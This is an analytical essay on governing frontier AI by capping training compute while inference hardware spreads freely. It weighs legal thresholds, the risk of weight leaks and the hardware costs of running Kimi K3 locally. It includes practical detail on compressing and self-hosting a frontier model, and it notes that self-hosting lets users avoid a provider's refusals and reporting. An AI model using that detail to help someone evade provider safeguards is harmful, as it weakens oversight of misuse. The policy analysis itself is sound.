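# Governing frontier AI through training compute while inference hardware spreads freely

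## Training, inference and the rules that count training compute

Compute governance regulates artificial intelligence through the computing hardware it requires. A model needs hardware for training and then for inference, when people use the trained model. Most compute-based rules impose special duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train. Most of these rules do not cover inference hardware, which gets cheaper and more efficient every year.

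A government could take this division to its extreme, strictly controlling the machines that can train the strongest models and placing no controls on the machines that run them. Judging such a policy requires some understanding of how models are trained and used, and of what the existing rules count.

A language model consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the AGORA database's copy of California's law on advanced AI, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

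Training is the search for good values for the model's numerical weights. The model receives some text and predicts each next token, which is a short word or part of one. A program then calculates how to change every weight to make the prediction slightly better, applies the changes, and repeats the process with more text, for trillions of tokens. Developers call the first long round pre-training. Later rounds, called post-training, teach the model to do things such as follow instructions. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, without changing its weights.

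Training and inference therefore place different demands on hardware. In training, thousands of chips each process a share of the text, and they must pool their corrections before the next step can begin, because that step starts from the corrected weights. One slow connection delays all the chips, so developers pack them closely together, link them with very fast networks and keep them running for weeks or months. In inference, one person's question does not depend on the answer to another's, so an operator with ten times the customers can install ten times as many copies of the model, in different countries if it wants. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likewise describes training as running on a closed system, usually a supercomputer, while each generated text uses its own copy of the model and can be produced on separate machines.

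### Counting the operations

The rules count compute in FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model's weights, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at that speed.

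Two approximations cover most of what follows:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters, for each token

Parameters are the model's weights. The 2 comes from one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token. Training does the same work, then runs backwards through the model to find the corrections. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which brings the total to 6. Active parameters are the weights that a given token uses. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a small share of their weights, so only that share counts, and in practice this holds for the training formula too.

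Training a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as sixty billion such answers.

The H100, the Nvidia chip that many policy papers use as a yardstick, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At half that speed, a realistic rate for a well-run cluster, 3,000 H100s need about 94 days for the training run. One answer takes less than half a second of arithmetic on a single H100, though the real wait is longer because memory usually limits the speed. If a hundred million people each ask for ten answers a day, their combined inference uses more compute than the training run after two months, but that work doesn't have to be done in one place.

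### Why regulators count training compute

The training formula needs only two numbers, and the developer chooses both before the run starts, so a regulator can ask about a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler emphasize this advantage because the obvious alternatives, testing a model's capabilities and counting its users, are possible only after the model has been built. An outsider can also check the compute figure. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models include two ways to estimate it, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time, with an allowance for idle capacity. A cloud company can make this estimate for a customer's training run without learning how the model works.

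Rules that count training compute rely on its link to what a model can do, which is substantial but loose in places. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Training with more compute also tends to cost more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without a special exemption.

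Compute is also attractive to regulate because few companies supply the key parts of AI chips and large data centers are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce an AI treaty, lists the bottlenecks in the chip supply. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the lithography machines used to make them, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory. According to the study, satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s.

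That figure is more reassuring when the compute threshold is high. The 3,000 chips in the example above fall below the satellite line, although the model they produce exceeds the European Union's threshold. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 94 days needs about 25,000 H100s, and a run of 10^24 only about 250. The argument that training happens at a few conspicuous sites is sound for the largest runs but gets weaker as runs get smaller. It also concerns training clusters, and AI chips in general are much harder to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, in a search aimed at large facilities, had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

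### The thresholds in law and in draft

Three existing laws use a training-compute threshold, as did a US executive order that is no longer in force. The most restrictive draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, provides a full treaty text under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap training worldwide.

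| Rule | Threshold (training FLOP) | What applies above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; the provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency reports and incident reports; for large developers, a published safety framework | Enacted 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
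| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Signed 19 December 2025; amended in 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Notice to the government, safety-test results, account of how the developer secures the weights | Issued 30 October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
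| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 | Prohibition of the training run | Draft of November 2025; no state has adopted it |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^22 | Declaration, prior approval and monitoring | Same draft |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^23, post-training only | Prohibition of further training on existing models | Same draft |

The European figure of 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the official online text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the Commission can also classify models below that figure as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The duties took effect in August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The European Commission guidelines use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help determine which models count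 as general-purpose.

California and New York define a frontier model in nearly identical words, as one trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for the developer's later modifications. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then deliberately brought it closer to California's law, partly by tying the heaviest duties to a developer's revenue. Two law-firm alerts, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, trace the changes. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) also set the act's starting date of 1 January 2027. From that date, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether that state's definitions still fit the technology.

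The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the two states' 10^26, which makes a large difference to who falls under the rules. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that in April 2025 some 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. They expected between 103 and 306 models above the lower figure by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above the higher one. On this forecast, a fixed threshold that at first covered only a few companies will eventually cover many.

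Executive Order 14110 had two features that the later American laws lack. It set a much lower training-compute threshold for biological models, because specialized scientific models can be hazardous at a small fraction of the compute used to train a language model. It also required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed. Heim and Koessler point out that this requirement applied to possessing the clusters, which could be used to run models as well as train them.

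No law in the table prohibits training a model. Heim and Koessler would not prohibit it on the basis of a compute threshold alone either. They call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and want to use it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, the results of which would determine the developer's obligations. Scher and colleagues disagree with them more about how much harm is at stake than about how well compute measures risk. They agree that limits based on capabilities would be better, but no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and if the harm in question is extinction, examining the model afterwards is too late.

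MIRI sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24, to leave room for better algorithms. Oversight starts at 10^22 because sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, take about a week to reach it, so a hobbyist is unlikely to do so by accident. The same chips would need two years to reach the ban. (Both times assume faster 8-bit arithmetic.) The separate limit of 10^23 is for models that already exist. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many were open to download. Scher and colleagues think it is hopeless to stop people from using these open models, but feasible to prevent large-scale changes to them. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, still gave the same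 three figures in August 2026.

The draft also bases its legal definition of training on the technical distinction between changing a model's parameters and using them. Any process that optimizes the parameters counts as a training run, from pre-training to a small later adjustment. Even clever prompting does not count, because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

### The training-only regime

Under the training-only regime, the government controls large training runs but not inference. Every training run above a FLOP threshold either needs permission or is illegal. The authorities know where all the clusters capable of such a run are, inspect them, and track new training hardware from the factory to its destination. Anyone may make, sell, export, buy and own inference hardware in any quantity. People and companies may run as much inference as they like without reporting it, and no separate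 rule limits who may hold a copy of a model's weights.

No government has adopted this simplified scheme whole. The laws in force are much less strict about training, placing duties on developers but not regulating the clusters themselves. Some also cover matters outside the scheme. California, for example, asks large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The MIRI draft comes closest on training, but it also restricts inference hardware. It would require every linked group of chips with more computing power or more memory than sixteen H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility, whatever the owner uses it for. Export controls on chips also usually cover hardware that can do both training and inference.

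Still, the simplified case has real appeal. The intrusive part of the regime would fall on a small number of very large sites, while hospitals, programmers and everyone else could go on running models without inspections. Scher and colleagues want to preserve much of that benefit, and they built their draft around training partly because controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". But they think governments would have to control inference as well unless the world stops before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm simply by running.

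## Why control of training depends on keeping the weights contained

A government that controls training and leaves inference alone is relying on four premises:

1. A model becomes dangerous only through a large training run.
2. Governments can see large runs and stop them.
3. The weights from a permitted run stay with people whom the rules reach.
4. What a model can do when training ends roughly limits what anyone can get out of it later.

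If all four are true, whoever controls the large training runs controls dangerous AI, no matter how many machines can run models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how states could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives two conditions for training thresholds to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models trained below the threshold must be harmless. Barnett treats the escape of a dangerous model as a separate problem that would force governments to monitor inference too. The training-only regime excludes inference monitoring, so it depends on the weights not escaping.

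### What fails with each premise

| If this premise is false | What can happen | What the government still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Danger needs a large training run | People train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody inspects | The largest models |
| Governments can see and stop large runs | Someone trains a dangerous model in secret, or in open defiance | Developers who comply |
| Weights stay with people the rules reach | Anyone with a copy runs a dangerous model on ordinary hardware | Who makes new models, but not who uses existing ones |
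| Capability at the end of training limits later capability | A model that passed inspection becomes dangerous afterwards | The model as it was on the day of the inspection |

Governments have some remedy for most of these failures. If small models are more capable than expected, regulators can lower the threshold. If inspectors miss a cluster, they can look harder for the next one. If users find a way to get dangerous work out of an approved model, its developer can restrict access, as long as nobody else has the weights. None of these measures affects a copy of the weights that is already outside the developer's control.

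Using a model takes both its weights and hardware to run them on. Where governments ration or monitor that hardware, it could provide a second barrier to misuse, because a thief who has the weights still needs to find somewhere to run them. A regime that controls only training deliberately removes this barrier, which leaves containment of the weights as the only safeguard against misuse of a dangerous model.

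Deleting the model does not reliably solve the problem either. Barnett points out that ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves more copies along the way. A developer that claims to have deleted them all cannot prove it to a rival state, and may have kept one.

A government can avoid relying on containment only if nobody trains a dangerous model. Both the MIRI draft agreement and Barnett's paper take this approach, which is why they would allow people to keep using today's models. It requires a very cautious threshold for what counts as dangerous. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any that people could modify into a harmful one, and any that could substantially help to build one. A licensing system that lets approved developers train the strongest models still relies on containment, because the dangerous weights exist and someone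 has to secure them.

### The cost of training and the cost of use

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without repeating the computation that trained it. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, that computation was about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training took 2.1 million H100-hours, and an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. The estimate assumes that the chips averaged a third of that speed. Other reasonable assumptions give 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

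The model has 117 billion parameters, but only 5.1 billion are active for any one token. The cost of using it follows from the approximation for inference compute:

- one token: 2 × 5.1 × 10^9 ≈ 10^10 FLOP
- ten million tokens: about 10^17 FLOP
- training compared with the ten-million-token job: 5 × 10^24 / 10^17 = 50 million

Ten million tokens is a large job, roughly seventy novels' worth of text. A single H100 would have needed 240 years to train the model but could do the arithmetic for this job in two and a half minutes. Memory limits make the job take longer, for example 28 hours at 100 tokens per second. At $1.80 per H100-hour, a rental price that Heim and Koessler assume and call optimistic, the training run costs $3.8 million and the job about $50.

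The size of the model hardly affects the ratio of training compute to inference compute. The number of active parameters appears in the formulas for both, so it cancels out, and the ratio is three times the training tokens divided by the tokens in the job. For any model trained on 20 trillion tokens or more, a ten-million-token job uses at most one six-millionth of the compute that training did. Bigger models need more memory, so fewer people can run them at home, but the imbalance remains. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run.

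Regulators can watch training because it takes so much compute, but anyone who copies the weights gets the result with almost none of that compute. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up 60.8 GiB, fit on one 80 GB chip and would take about nine minutes to copy over a one-gigabit connection. Compute limits can't catch someone who then uses the copied weights, because a limit low enough to cover 10^17 FLOP would apply to any few minutes' work on one chip.

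OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, concluded that it was not dangerous, and deliberately published its weights. Training the model took about half the compute of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about five times the limit in the MIRI draft agreement. That agreement would have made the training run illegal, but anyone with a single H100 could keep using existing copies.

### The comparison with nuclear controls

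Nuclear arms control is the usual precedent for inspecting something that states would rather hide. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. This is a fair precedent for inspecting training clusters. START inspectors counted items such as missiles and bombers, which, like a cluster of 25,000 chips, are large and can only be in one place at a time. Weights take up little physical space and can be copied to many places at once.

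Model weights are harder to contain than the material for a nuclear weapon because they can be copied. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a substantial industrial plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one weapon. If someone steals that much uranium, a careful inventory will reveal the loss. The thief can make about one bomb, which uses up the material, so a second bomb requires another theft. Someone who steals weights by copying the file leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing. The thief can make a thousand more copies, and running the model doesn't use it up.

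Model weights resemble nuclear weapon designs more than fissile material, because they can be copied. Weapon designs have leaked to several countries, but non-proliferation has survived because a design is useless without fissile material. Scarce inference hardware would limit the use of a stolen model in the same way. Under a regime that controls only training, however, that hardware is for sale everywhere, so people need only a copy of the weights to run the model.

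### The dispute over compute and risk

Containing the weights from large training runs matters this much only if the danger comes from large runs. Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disputes that in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concludes that existing thresholds are likely to fail.

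Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older Falcon 180B. On a public leaderboard, the best scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. She also lists ways to improve a model that add little or nothing to its training FLOP, such as giving it a search tool or letting it reason at greater length. She notes that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP as a threshold. She would replace the fixed threshold with one adjusted to each year's models, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

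The leaderboard comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare models by parameter count rather than training compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, whereas Falcon 180B was trained on only 3.5 trillion. By the standard approximation, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon 180B took 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon is therefore about 22 times larger but used only about five times as much training compute. This still supports Hooker's point that better data and methods can substitute for compute, but much less strongly.

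Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a short policy primer based on Hooker's essay, argues that training compute does not determine what a model can do, and that capability does not determine risk. Heim and Koessler accept both points. They describe compute as only loosely linked to prediction error, error to capability, and capability to risk, but they think Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They argue that compute has an advantage over benchmark scores as a first filter. A developer can deliberately lower a benchmark score without making the model much less useful, but cutting training compute while using the same methods produces a worse model. Later examination can correct the filter's mistakes, and the EU allows a provider to show that a model above its compute threshold poses no systemic risk.

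How much Hooker's objections matter therefore depends on what happens after a model's training compute is counted. If crossing the threshold only leads to an examination, the developer of a harmless model above it has to spend some time and do some paperwork. Heim and Koessler would leave many of the risks from models below the threshold to other laws. The training-only regime has no later stage, and no other control applies to a dangerous model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler's defense of thresholds doesn't extend to a regime like this one, and they didn't intend it to.

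Specialized biological models are a hard case for both sides. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for biology generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, which puts them within reach of many more people, and they are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for these tools. Hooker observes that one biological model had already passed the US threshold of 10^23 operations by a factor of six without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors.

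Later work has strengthened Hooker's case in some respects. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls the claim that training compute determines capability false at the frontier, citing extra compute at inference, software that turns models into agents, and the compression of models onto consumer hardware. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, and instead defines frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), describes falling training costs as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of governance.

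The most awkward finding for the regime is that existing limits allow enough compute for several harmful campaigns, according to estimates in *Small models, big threats* (2026). Lowering the limits to block them would also disrupt ordinary work such as transcribing calls, filtering spam and predicting protein structures. These campaigns are far less severe than the extinction that worries MIRI, but they show that regulators cannot always make the first premise hold by changing the limits.

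On the other side, Ruiloba Portilla compared benchmark results and found that models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget. That supports Heim and Koessler's expectation that later improvements won't let a model skip several generations of training. Even Ansari keeps training thresholds as a necessary first screen. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper, finds "a clear lack of consensus" on compute thresholds. Some researchers want them, some reject them, and others would use them only alongside measures tied more closely to the risk.

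The strongest models at any given time still tend to come from very large training runs, which is a good reason to watch those runs. But the regime works only if everything below the threshold is safe, and the evidence doesn't support that.

### Fewer developers, fewer leaks

Supporters of the regime can defend it even if weights sometimes leak. Controlling training limits how many organizations can create new frontier models, and therefore how many places those models can leak from.

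Price alone won't keep the number of developers small. By Heim and Koessler's figures, renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26, which many companies and every sizable state can afford. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of large models will grow, which adds to the problem because each model, even one from an existing developer, is a separate set of weights to guard.

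Suppose, for illustration, that every developer with frontier weights has a 5% chance of losing them in any year, independently of the others. With fifty developers, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 92%. If controls on training reduce the number of developers to five, that chance falls to 23%. Over five years, however, it rises to 72% even with five developers, and a single leak is enough to put a model into general circulation. Having fewer developers may also make each one a more tempting target, since rarer weights are worth more to a thief. A single developer can also end containment by publishing its weights.

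The defense is stronger for the period after a leak. A thief gets one finished model and, without a large cluster, cannot train its successor. Licensed developers can, and they can use the newer model to find and repair weaknesses that the stolen one might exploit. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues similarly that, as capabilities spread in general, responsible work at the frontier can give others time to prepare defenses. How useful that time is depends on whether the stolen model's capabilities stay roughly the same after the leak and on how soon someone outside the regime can train an equivalent.

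## The hardware needed to run a frontier-scale model outside a data center

Once a model's weights are outside its developer's control, the hardware needed to run the model determines who can use it. A machine needs enough memory to run the model properly, and the speed of that memory limits how fast the model can answer one user. The cost of each answer depends largely on how many users share the machine.

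Anyone can measure what it takes to run Kimi K3, because the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its weights in July 2026. The leading American developers don't disclose the size of their models. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, the model came close to the best closed models of that month on some tests and trailed them on others. It scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the expert-written questions of Humanity's Last Exam, without tools, it scored 43.5 against 53.3 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

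### Memory for the weights and the context

The weights take up a predictable amount of memory:

- memory in bytes = total parameters × bits per weight / 8

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored at 4 bits, so the formula gives 1.4 TB. The actual files take up 1.56 TB because Moonshot left parts of the model at higher precision, and those parts greatly affect speed.

Like other mixture-of-experts models, K3 contains many small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a technical profile from a chip-research firm, reports that 92 layers have 896 experts each, of which 16 work on any one token. The dimensions it lists imply 2.72 trillion parameters in these experts. Each parameter takes 4.25 bits, 4 for the weight itself and 0.25 for its share of an 8-bit scale factor used by 32 weights, so the experts take up 1,446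 GB. The remaining 55 billion or so parameters work on every token. At 16 bits each they add 111 GB, for a total of 1,557 GB.

A running model also keeps a record of the text so far, so that it doesn't have to reprocess all of it for each new token. In most models this record grows with every token. In K3, only 24 of the 93 layers keep a growing record, and the other 69 keep a fixed-size summary that they overwrite. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a post by developers of the model-serving program SGLang, puts the growing part at about 27 KB per token and the fixed part at 54 MB on each of eight chips. A 10,000-token conversation therefore needs about 0.7 GB in total, and a million-token one about 27 GB. If all 93 layers kept a growing record, the longer conversation would need more than 100 GB.

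For a single user, then, the weights take up most of the memory. Eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, with 288 GB of memory each, can hold K3 with about 700 GB to spare. The older B200 has less memory, so K3 needs sixteen of them, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the developers of another serving program. vLLM's deployment instructions, *Kimi-K3* (2026), also include a tested configuration with sixteen H200s in two machines.

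### Speed for one user

To produce a token, the chips must read every weight that the token uses. The next token depends on the one before, so for a single user the reading starts again each time. This sets an upper limit:

- tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

To run K3, the chips must read about 137 GB of weights for each token. The router chooses 16 experts in each of 92 layers, and their 4-bit weights come to 26 GB. The model's other weights are 16-bit, and all 111 GB of them are read for every token. The September 2026 hardware guide from Featherless, a company that sells access to hosted models, uses a figure of 52 GB. That is much too low, because it counts all 104 billion active parameters at 4 bits each.

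A server whose ordinary memory delivers 400 GB per second could produce at most 3 tokens per second. A B300 reads about 8 TB per second, so eight of them could produce at most about 470. Real machines fall well short of these calculated limits. The Turkish Nvidia distributor Openzeka (2026) measured 101 tokens per second for one user on eight B300s. vLLM's developers measured 111 on eight closely related GB300 chips, and LMSYS measured about 113.

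With only one user, these machines spend much of their time on things other than reading weights. The LMSYS team found that each token set off hundreds of tiny operations, each with its own delay, and that the eight chips repeatedly had to wait for one another's results. By changing only the software, they went from 44 tokens per second in their first working version to 113, with the largest share of the gain coming from faster communication between the chips. Anyone who buys eight accelerators can later download such improvements.

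Speculative decoding gets around the limit because one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and K3 checks all of them in one pass. This raised the speed for one user to 331 tokens per second in vLLM's test and about 423 in LMSYS's. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass when writing code and 2.6 in creative writing.

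### Throughput for many users

When many people use K3 at once, the machine can read a weight once and apply it to every token that needs it. Serving 64 users cuts the reading per token by less than a factor of 64, because different tokens need different experts. If tokens picked their experts at random, a batch of 64 would use about 68% of the experts in each layer. One pass would then read 1.1 TB, or 17 GB per token instead of 137 GB. This would raise the calculated ceiling for eight B300s to about 3,700 tokens per second in total. Openzeka measured 1,759 tokens per second, or 27 for each of 64 users, which is faster than most people read.

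Arithmetic speed does not limit the machine at that load. By the approximation for inference compute, 1,759 tokens per second takes 3.7 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A single H100 can do more than twice that at its peak, and a B300 is considerably faster.

Openzeka tested with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens, which is much easier than the work people now give to agents. The LMSYS team replayed real coding sessions, many with around 100,000 tokens of context, on eight GB300s. The usual way of splitting a model puts a full copy of each session's growing record on every chip, so memory ran short and output collapsed at 16 simultaneous sessions. When the team spread the records over the chips instead, the machine held 12.2 million tokens of context rather than 1.5 million and produced 541 tokens per second for 48 sessions. For long agent tasks, a machine of this size can serve dozens of users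 rather than hundreds.

The chips that share one copy of K3 need very fast links, because they exchange results at every layer. The cloud company CoreWeave therefore runs each copy on eight chips within one rack's internal network, and fits up to nine copies in a 72-chip rack.

### Compressing the model

Quantization cuts the memory requirement by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take one of sixteen values and a 2-bit weight one of four. K3 loses nothing at 4 bits, because Moonshot trained it at that precision in the later stages. Going lower does damage the model. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that makes software for running and fine-tuning models locally, compares several versions with the original:

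| Version | File size | Average bits per weight | Same first choice of token as the original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original precision | 1,560 GB | 4.5 | 100% | 1.46 |
| "2-bit", larger | 861 GB | 2.5 | 90% | 1.74 |
| "2-bit", smaller | 711 GB | 2.0 | 84% | 2.13 |
| "1-bit" | 594 GB | 1.7 | 79% | 2.58 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A value of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

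Agreement with the original doesn't measure success at a task, because a different token may be a harmless synonym or a wrong variable name that breaks a program. Mistakes also build up over a long task. Unsloth calls the smallest version in the table "surprisingly usable", while Featherless considers the 861 GB version the smallest that still behaves like K3 and reports that even this one gets worse at long chains of reasoning. Both have an interest in the answer, since Unsloth distributes the compressed files and Featherless sells an alternative to them. The agreement figures support Featherless's caution for the long tasks that make a frontier model worth stealing.

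A compressed model's quality depends on the compression method as well as the size. Unsloth tested another group's 619 GB version, slightly larger than Unsloth's own smallest one, and measured a perplexity of 54.6, which indicates that it is practically useless. Compressing a new model well takes skill, but only one person has to do it and upload the result. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, for example, fits on a single machine with eight H200s and leaves room for about 700,000 tokens of context.

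### Moving experts to ordinary memory

Ordinary server memory is slower than accelerator memory but costs much less per gigabyte. With a mixture-of-experts model, a graphics card can hold the weights that every token uses, while the server's main memory holds the experts and its processor does their arithmetic. For each token, K3 then needs only 26 GB of expert weights from main memory. At 400 GB per second, that raises the calculated ceiling from 3 tokens per second to 15, before counting the time the graphics card needs for its share.

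The research system *KTransformers* does this and works best with few users, because the arithmetic for a large batch soon overwhelms an ordinary processor. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang that also lets the owner keep the most used experts on the card. Keeping those experts there helps less with models like K3, whose developers train the router to spread work evenly among them all.

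People have run K3 at home this way, but slowly. One user got about 4 tokens per second from a 2-bit version on a machine with 768 GB of memory and two RTX 5090 gaming cards, according to Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second*. The machine read its prompt at 50 to 70 tokens per second, so a coding agent that first has to read 100,000 tokens of source code would need almost half an hour before it wrote anything.

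With too little memory, the machine has to fetch weights from disk. According to Unsloth's guide to Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier and smaller model, this cuts speed from between 5 and 10 tokens per second to less than one. Daily News' *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* reports that another user got 0.23 tokens per second for K3 from a workstation with 512 GB of memory and two professional graphics cards, and fetching weights from disk may explain that speed.

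Smaller models already run well on this kind of hardware. In a test called *Why DeepSeek-V3.2 Appears Slower Than Kimi-K2.5*, a server with one processor and 768 GB of memory ran DeepSeek-V3.2, about a quarter of K3's size, at 14 to 15 tokens per second. The chipmaker AMD publishes instructions, *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally*, for running Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 on a few linked desktops.

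### What the hardware costs

The cheapest plan for running K3 at full precision comes from a user in a discussion on Moonshot AI's page for the model. It combines a used two-processor server, 1.5 TB of older DDR4 memory and two old data-center graphics cards, for $6,230 to $9,150 in total. The user, who had not yet built it, expected 3 to 6 tokens per second at a peak power draw of about 1 kW.

Others in the discussion called this price impossible. One put the cost of 1.5 TB of new DDR5 memory at around $50,000, and another quoted $1,800 for a used 128 GB DDR4 module, or about $22,000 for twelve. The plan's two cards also have only 64 GB between them, but the weights that every token uses take up 111 GB, so the user would have to compress those as well. Forum posts are weak evidence for prices, but those who replied agreed that memory is now by far the largest expense. By their figures, the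 complete server costs about $25,000 to $55,000.

Accelerators cost much more. Featherless puts the price of a machine with eight H200s at $320,000 to $420,000. Running K3 at full precision takes two of these machines, which together cost about $740,000. Renting is cheaper for short periods. Sixteen H200s cost about $1,650 a day at Featherless's median rate of $4.29 per H200-hour.

| Hardware | Price | Power | What it can run | Output |
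|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 gaming card, 32 GB | Under $2,500 (2025) | 0.6 kW | Models of about 30 billion parameters at 4 bits | At most about 110 tokens per second if all parameters are active (calculated) |
| Server with 768 GB to 1.5 TB of ordinary memory and two graphics cards | $25,000 to $55,000 for 1.5 TB (forum prices, 2026) | 1 kW or more | K3, compressed or at full precision depending on memory | About 4 tokens per second for 2-bit K3 (measured, 768 GB) |
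| Machine with eight accelerators | $320,000 to $420,000 with H200s (2026) | 10 to 14 kW | K3 at about 2.5 bits on H200s, at full precision on B300s | 101 tokens per second for one user, 1,759 for 64 (measured on B300s) |

The home server is a poor way to save money. At 1 kW and 4 tokens per second, generating a million tokens takes 69 hours and 69 kWh, or about $10 of electricity at 15 cents per kWh. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for a service that is many times faster. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* puts the cost on accelerators that are kept busy at 8 to 26 cents per million tokens, though that figure appears to count input as well as output. The main reason to run a frontier model at home is privacy, which appeals to people with confidential documents and also to people whose requests a provider would refuse or report.

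### Last year's frontier on a gaming card

A gaming card with 32 GB of memory cannot run K3 by itself, since even the "1-bit" version is almost twenty times too large. But in August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on one top gaming card trailed the frontier by only 6 to 12 months on a set of benchmarks.

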